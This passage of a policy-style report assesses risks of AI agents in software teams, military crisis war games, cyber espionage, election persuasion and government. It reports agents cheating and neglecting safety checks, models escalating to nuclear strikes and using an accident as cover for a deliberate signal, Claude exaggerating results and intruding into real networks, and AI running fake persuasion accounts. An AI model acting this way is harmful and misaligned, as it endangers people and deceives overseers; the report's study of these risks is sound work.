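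Teams usually produced less safe results than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. In another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

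Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the assembled software, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the fault when they noticed it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

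Another Claude model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts after the researchers told it how each run had turned out. Knowing the outcomes could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models.

A ministry might reasonably prefer cheaper software that misses more patients, but the team could deliver it without any agent having weighed that choice. Group chats and reviews by fellow agents didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

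The two studies have conflicting implications for how much agents should share. An agent has to see the whole system to notice that the system will miss patients, but it may also learn to cheat from seeing its teammates' work. A safety lead that deletes bad work from the shared files might address both problems, though neither study tested this.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should stop short of full autonomy. It ranks systems on five levels. At the lowest, a model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses which branch of a program to run, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

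Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up some control at each level, and that this increases the risks. They examine 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. In a multi-step agent, unlike a simple system, a wrong answer leads to further errors, and steps that look safe individually can combine to do harm. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the final level, the agent writes its own code, which can open gaps the developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this level, and favour systems that leave people some control.

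The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. This supports having people check a computer's output before weapons are used. But the computers were decision-support systems, so the false alarm also shows how dangerous an error in such a system can be.

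Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy is out of date. Their text describes systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running code, which ordinary coding agents now do routinely. By the table's wording, a coding agent would be fully autonomous even if a person approved every command, and a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover some of the most widely used ones. The text's wording is better because it tests whether a system can go beyond its constraints.

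One reply to the argument is that benefits also rise with autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for several values, including efficiency and help for users, though not for the final step to full autonomy. They acknowledge that supporters of human-level AI hope it will help with climate change and hunger, but answer that people should keep some control over it too. The reply is harder to dismiss for everyday work, because an agent saves little work if an official has to approve every step. Autonomy saves the most time on long jobs, where errors also have the most room to compound.

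Another reply is that limited permissions contain the harm. The unsupervised agent with only a calculator can do little harm, which is a strong objection to any rule based on autonomy alone. But limits only help if they work, and in the four simulation incidents everyone thought Claude was cut off from the internet when it wasn't. A ministry that relies on permissions has to test them with the agent running.

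Advisory systems fail too. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) argues from a literature review that agents and older AI systems share a basic weakness, since both meet situations unlike those they were built for. An agent may cope better, because it can adapt where an older system needs retraining. The paper still considers agents too unreliable for high-risk fields such as healthcare, because they do not yet adapt well enough. But replacing an agent with an adviser gains little if staff approve its output as readily as some Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender's.

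Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, and a ministry can apply it to individual permissions without banning a whole class of agents. The vaccine software could move doses between clinics overnight without approval, because a van can bring them back the next day. It should need the pharmacist's approval to cancel an order if the factory will sell that order to someone else within the hour.

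## Judging the risk in military crises and cyber operations

If the vaccine software sends a van to the wrong clinic, someone can call it back, but in a confrontation between two states, the other side may respond to an agent's mistake before anyone notices it. No government is publicly known to have let an agent manage a military crisis, so the evidence on that risk comes from simulations. In cyber operations, agents already work on real networks, and the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

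### How agents could make a crisis worse

Suppose two states dispute a strait. Each navy has an agent that watches the area and may move patrol ships and change alert levels without approval.

1. A storm pushes a dozen fishing boats across the line. The eastern navy's agent labels them a militia and sends two patrol ships.
2. The western agent detects the ships and switches on the radars of the coastal missile batteries.
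3. The eastern agent detects the radars and sends aircraft.
4. The western agent moves missile launchers out of their depots.

Each step is a reasonable precaution against the one before, and the agents could order all four within minutes. By the time the foreign ministers speak to each other, each has pictures that seem to show the other side preparing to attack.

Human commanders can escalate in the same way, but usually slowly enough to leave time to talk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which analyses how smaller conflicts could draw in the great powers, lists the loss of this time as one route to escalation. Autonomous systems and AI-assisted targeting leave less time for human judgement, and diplomats may not keep up.

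The wording of the goal can add to the danger. For an agent ordered to keep control of the strait, pulling back counts as failure. But a human captain with the same orders also knows that the government doesn't want a war over fishing boats.

Governments read each other's moves as messages, and when a patrol ship appears, somebody normally decided to send it. If an AI agent sent it, perhaps no official intended anything, but the other government can't tell. Blaming the software wouldn't settle the question, because a state would also do that after a deliberate probe.

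Each navy can test its own agent, but not against its rival's, which is secret. The peace research institute SIPRI warns in its essay *Before it's too late* that autonomous systems cooperating at scale could have unpredictable results for international security. The agents in the strait can cause trouble just by reacting to each other, without cooperating.

### The first war-game experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which eight copies of one model each led a fictional nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. They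 ran each model ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack, for a total of 150 simulations.

The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, though most of the increases in the study were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched nuclear strikes, which made up 0.1 to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and about 7% for GPT-4-Base. The neutral scenario was not entirely neutral, because the researchers had given some nations conflicting goals.

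*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national-security experts responded to a fictional crisis near Taiwan between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Over two moves, 48 teams of experts, 214 people in all, chose which of 21 possible actions to recommend to the president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

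GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. On some actions, the models were more restrained than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use an AI weapon for automated targeting.

The president's instructions told players to protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities than when it left them out. Telling a model to avoid escalation evidently doesn't guarantee restraint, at least when that is its third priority.

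The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for a real staff. Their members hardly disagreed, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer contests with more recent models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. That made 21 games, with 329 turns in total. A turn worked like this:

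1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could believe its rival.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. A side that gained enough territory won outright.
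5. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made them more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, featured in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

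GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of all the games it played. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight against other models. A tester who tried only the open-ended games would have called it safe, even passive. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the games with a deadline also had different storylines.

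All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. In the main text, Payne attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to accidents that worsened a less extreme choice, though some footnotes describe them as deliberate. Payne includes both in GPT-5.2's totals, so the 95% figure may also include weapons used by accident.

The accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, also show how machines might misread each other's intentions. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its rival would probably see it as part of a plan, and used it as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal.

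How a crisis went also depended on which models played each other. A game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout in 7 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of a different scenario without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### How much depends on the rules

In Payne's game, a state that made concessions while its rival attacked would lose territory and eventually the game. Unsurprisingly, no state conceded.

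*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and at first set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

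League and Dawson suspect that the goal causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. An armed force can reduce the risk by rewriting its instructions if the goal is the main cause, but if the training text is, the model will lean towards escalation whatever the instructions. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede that they can't separate the two explanations.

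Better instructions reduced escalation in at least one case. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the model's escalation still rose during the game, only more slowly. Instructions can also increase escalation, since commanders under pressure may write goals that reward winning.

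The largest test with newer models, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measures what they advise on single decisions. Experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios, including repeats and versions with different countries or wording. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

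*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes nearly the opposite test, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. According to the prompt, the state's leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed a win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Four of the models launched in more than 80% of runs under every condition.

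GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose or used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a whole crisis | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on a final move where launching guaranteed a win | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

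Part of the gap comes from counting single answers in one study and whole games in another. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A leader with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of such games. That is still far below 64%, so most of the difference probably comes from the situation, including deadlines, opponents who retaliate and rules that favour the bolder side. None of these percentages can be used as a general estimate of the risk that GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike.

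The rules also affect how games end. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model-run games in which nuclear use was usually limited and most ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner.

### Which country and which language

Models also give different advice to different states. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, and in 10% when advising the United States. The researchers caution that some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Models advising China often mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

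That defence is less convincing for an informal test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) put the model in charge of a fictional country that could save 1,000 of its civilians only by launching a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This is a blogger's experiment with few runs, but anyone can repeat it on a system under assessment.

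Language made a comparable difference in Touchent's board game. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another version, the model's side was already winning and the prompt was always in English. Telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93% to 37%. If a ministry tests an AI adviser in English and then uses it in another language, the test results may no longer apply.

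### Models as advisers to leaders

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI, which produced NDM Bench with CSIS, also says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make such decisions. The experiments that make a model head of state therefore test an arrangement that nobody proposes.

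A model can still influence a leader who makes the final decision. Models' reluctance to recommend nuclear use is reassuring, but a staff that regularly sees nuclear threats among the options may come to see them as normal. The advice is also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once before briefing a president wouldn't know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation.

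Nobody has shown that such advice changes what leaders do in a nuclear crisis. In the aircraft experiments, people sometimes followed wrong advice from an AI, but they had seconds to decide and nothing at stake. The benchmark does not yet measure how the models' advice affects people's decisions, and it has no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that military planners should not use war games run with language models without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin sees a risk in the referee as well as the players, because a model that decides what each move leads to can escalate the crisis through its description of events, even when every player is cautious. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, which is a better use of them than forecasting wars.

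### The case that AI could calm a crisis

Supporters of AI in crisis decisions argue that leaders already have too little time. Suppose radar shows incoming missiles and a president has 15 minutes to decide how to respond. If the staff need 10 minutes to compare the radar with other sensors and list the options, the president has 5 left. An agent that does the same work in 1 minute leaves 14. It might also flag that no satellite detected a launch, and a well-instructed model might suggest a way out of the crisis that an angry staff had overlooked.

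A speaker on a Lawfare podcast replies that automated systems failed several times during the Cold War and that people prevented disaster by stepping back. The false alarm of 1980, one of these failures, gives some support to both sides, because software could have compared the warning systems faster than people did. That speed would have helped only if the software's data came from independent sensors. An agent that relied on the same faulty computer would have wrongly confirmed an attack.

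The president also has to keep the nine minutes the agent saves. If the armed forces use them to launch sooner, or a rival shortens its own procedures because it fears a faster attack, both sides end up with less time than before. Calmer machines may also be less restrained. Payne points out that intense fear helped hold back Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may reason about nuclear war without that fear.

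More information and more time would probably reduce the risk of war by mistake. They would do less to restrain a leader who wants to win, because the same AI system can also find the best moment to attack. An assessor should ask who gets the time the system saves and whether procedures protect that time.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that in September it had detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. They broke into a small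 number of the targets.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, mainly to approve important steps such as moving from research to a break-in. On the scale of user roles, they were approvers, at level 4. They also chose the targets. The estimate therefore measures the AI's share of the work more than its control over the operations.

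Security researchers soon raised doubts. Anthropic had not released the technical traces that firms usually share to help others look for the same intruder, and outsiders couldn't check the percentage or the link to China. It also didn't explain what it had counted as a unit of work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic itself reported that Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

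Later events have weakened Tentler's doubt. In the simulation incidents described earlier, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems though nobody intended them to, so an agent can clearly do this kind of work. Those incidents don't confirm the 80 to 90% figure or who was behind the campaign.

They do show how a cyber operation could start a crisis. Had one of those systems belonged to a foreign defence ministry, its staff would have seen an intrusion from an American company's model. They would have had little reason to believe that the model had mistakenly treated their system as part of an exercise. Even a deliberate intrusion is ambiguous, because an operation to steal files and one to shut down a power station may begin in the same way.

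### The US Army's cyber agents

Armed forces are now building agents for their own networks. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen soldiers and civilians, in April 2026. The team started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and by October had "mapped out" a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts.

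The agents first train and work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real network. People check their work and retrain them, and over time the agents move into the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. There, a person reviews an agent's work before the pair starts the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says it treats each agent like a human operator at a basic level and relaxes the limits as the agent learns. He says none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

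Starting with narrow permissions and a sandbox is sensible, and a review after every task is more than many companies do. But the command has not published how many tasks the agents have done or how often reviewers found errors. A record without incidents is also good evidence only if somebody would have noticed an incident, and the Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip only after 81 days.

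Loosening the limits on agents differs from loosening them for human operators, because a model update can change every agent in the team at once. After an update, the command should therefore narrow the permissions again until the new version has passed the tests the old one passed.

The word "protection" also leaves it unclear what the agents may do. Eubank says the limits draw on lessons from both defending and attacking networks, so it is unclear whether the agents will attack. Even a purely defensive agent could cause an international incident if it followed an intruder into a server abroad. An assessor should find out whether the agents can change anything outside the Army's network. The same question applies to Project Griffin, a separate Army effort to buy defensive agents from industry. By October, it had narrowed more than 100 proposals to two.

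### Comparing the evidence

| | Military crises | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Many simulated decisions | A few reported cases |
| Main sources | Universities and think tanks, sometimes with a supplier | The companies and armed forces that run the agents |
| What it establishes | Goals, rules, country and language can change a model's choices | Agents can do this work on real networks |
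| What is missing | A real crisis, and leaders who receive the advice | Operations that nobody detected or disclosed |

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis a thousand times and change one word to find out what causes a model to escalate, but they can't use the results to estimate how likely a real war is. A real intrusion proves that intrusions of that kind are possible. A few cases aren't enough to estimate how often they happen, and the public hears mainly about the operations that someone caught and chose to announce.

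The risk in cyber operations therefore needs attention first. An organisation that runs such agents should keep complete logs and let outside investigators read them, which would answer most of the questions Anthropic's report left open. For a system that advises on military crises, the assessor should repeat each question many times, swap the countries, and test the system with a goal that rewards winning and with one that rewards a settlement.

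Both navies in the strait can limit their agents now, without waiting for better evidence. Each agent can monitor the water and suggest moves without restriction. But a person should approve any action the other side can detect, such as sending a ship or switching on a radar, because the other side will assume the government decided to do it.

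## Judging the risk in politics and government

Voters often can't tell whether software wrote a message they received, or whether it also chose to send it to them. People who worry about AI in elections often treat the two as the same thing. A similar distinction applies in government offices, between software that advises an official and software that carries out a policy.

### Three uses of AI in a campaign

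Take a candidate for mayor who promises free buses. The campaign could use AI in three ways:

| Use | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Voter analytics | Estimates which residents like the idea and which may not vote | Decide whom to contact and what to tell them |
| Content generation | Writes a leaflet or makes a video | Choose the message, check it and send it out |
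| An agent that runs the operation | Picks an audience, posts, measures the response and adjusts | Set the goal and perhaps a budget |

Voter analytics is decision support. A content generator doesn't reach voters by itself, because somebody has to publish the video. An agent can reach them without that step, and it can go wrong in the same ways as agents in other fields. For example, if its goal is to win clicks, and a rumour that a rival will sell the bus depot gets more clicks than the bus timetable, it may spread the rumour.

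Tailoring messages to individual voters seems to add little persuasive power. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages a language model tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Campaigns may benefit more from using analytics to find supporters who need a push to act.

### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

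Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to a Poynter count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns had made little use of the technology before.

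In one case, PolitiFact checked fake clips of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, reading out real posts from X. These clips are an example of content generation. Campaigns paid the $187 million to promote such material, and that spending is not evidence that software chose the audiences or changed the ads in response to results. The difference matters for regulation because a rule that requires labels on synthetic video would cover the Talarico clips but would not cover an agent that sends genuine videos to audiences it has picked itself.

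In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, listed 33 AI ads, 48% of which carried a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September, it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The count reached 220 in October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). By then, more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

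The true share of ads without a label is probably even higher, because the project finds ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find. The project also describes its totals as an undercount.

None of these figures measures an effect on votes, which is hard to assess even for a single famous fake. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, during the period when parties are not supposed to discuss the election in the media, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, and according to SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, people still debate whether the recording decided the result. There is therefore strong evidence that campaigns use AI to make advertising, but weak evidence that it changes elections.

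### How much a conversation can persuade

Researchers have measured the effect of conversations with AI much more carefully. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), combines three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

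The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. An operator also does not need a leading company's model. When a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade, the effect rose from about 6 points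 to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Chatbots changed opinions about candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Scientific American describes an experiment with more than 2,000 American adults in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved preferences by a couple of points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points towards Harris among Trump supporters, and of up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed how they said they would vote.

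AI also persuades people better than skilled humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage came from volume, which a campaign could buy cheaply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

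Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Of the eight strategies in the second study, the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest signatures, although it was among the best at changing opinions. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An agent could therefore achieve more by finding the mayor's existing supporters and getting them to vote than by arguing with opponents.

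### Persuasion in ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used a normal assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

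The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

Part of the reason is that openings were rare. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the stealth group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the stealth assistant wrote a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users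 also rated the stealth assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The tenfold gap exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the stealth effect had weeks to fade before they measured it. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

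Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is convincing for a company that secretly gives its chatbot a political instruction, but less so for an agent that runs a campaign. Such an agent doesn't have to wait for users to mention the economy, because it can write to them first and try someone else when they don't answer. The risk depends most on how many people would reply and keep replying, which neither kind of experiment measures.

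### Agents that run the operation

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes what large operations of this kind might look like. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

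Much of the article is forecast, and it presents the harms as possibilities. One operator could control thousands of fake personas. A swarm may test millions of small variations of a message and spread the most effective ones, or harass a journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous. The documented cases are more modest and don't require an agent. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data.

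The article's own example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, is also a reason for caution, because 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, which limited its speed and raised its cost. But cheaper and faster posting would not by itself reach people outside that 1%.

Their more distinctive claim is that a swarm can make a view look popular. If 40 apparently unconnected neighbours oppose free buses, a resident may change position without hearing a good argument. The persuasion experiments tested one chatbot talking to one person, so they are not evidence for or against this claim. A convincing test would place a swarm in an online community and measure opinions before and after, which would be hard to do ethically.

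At least one real operation has let a model make some of its decisions. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. Claude went beyond generating content and also decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the content went viral. The case is therefore good evidence that such operations are possible, but not that they work. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert operations also reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

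To classify a tool that a campaign has bought, an election regulator can ask whether it can post or spend money without a person, whether it chooses who sees each message, and whether it uses the response to one message to change the next. A tool that does none of these things is a content generator, even if it makes lifelike videos.

### Government decisions

A risk score leaves the decision to an official, but when software carries out the policy itself, the person affected has to notice any mistake and prove it.

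When somebody in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, software gives the call handler a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Staff could compare it with the caller's account and the family's records. Automation bias is common among officials, but these staff appear to have used their own judgment.

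Australia's "Robodebt" scheme acted on its own calculations. From 2016, it compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the claimant couldn't supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed and on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The system then demanded that the benefits be repaid. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism". The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

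Robodebt followed a fixed procedure, so it was not an agent. An agent with the goal of recovering overpayments could choose which records to check, write to employers, negotiate repayments and decide whom to pursue first. It might do better than Robodebt by noticing that a claimant's work was seasonal and asking for payslips from those months. It might also learn that people with poor English rarely appeal, and concentrate on them.

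Such a pattern would be harder to challenge than Robodebt's. Lawyers could show that averaging was wrong, and the same argument applied to every debt based on it. An agent might reach each debt in a different way, so claimants would have to contest them one at a time, or an auditor would have to find the pattern in the logs. There is very strong evidence that automated government decisions can do mass harm, but little evidence about agents in this role, so the extra danger is inferred from how they behave elsewhere. This evidence is still enough to justify letting an agent gather payslips freely while requiring an official to approve each demand for money.

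### Agents that are loyal to a leader

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and half-heartedly, and within hours lawmakers had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome to the citizens who resisted and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

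Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of check. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Seizing or abusing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and they can refuse, delay or talk to the press.
2. AI systems may become able to do much of these people's work.
3. Whoever controls the systems can make them loyal to one person, openly or in secret, or can keep the most capable ones for a small group.
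4. A leader with such systems would no longer need the people who might have refused.

History supports the first step well. The second is only partly true today, since agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, though that share doubled between March and October. Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund gives the third some support, since the GPT and Gemini models switched goals when the researchers rewrote the models' instructions. That is desirable in an investment fund, but it also lets anyone who can edit the instructions redirect a whole staff of agents overnight.

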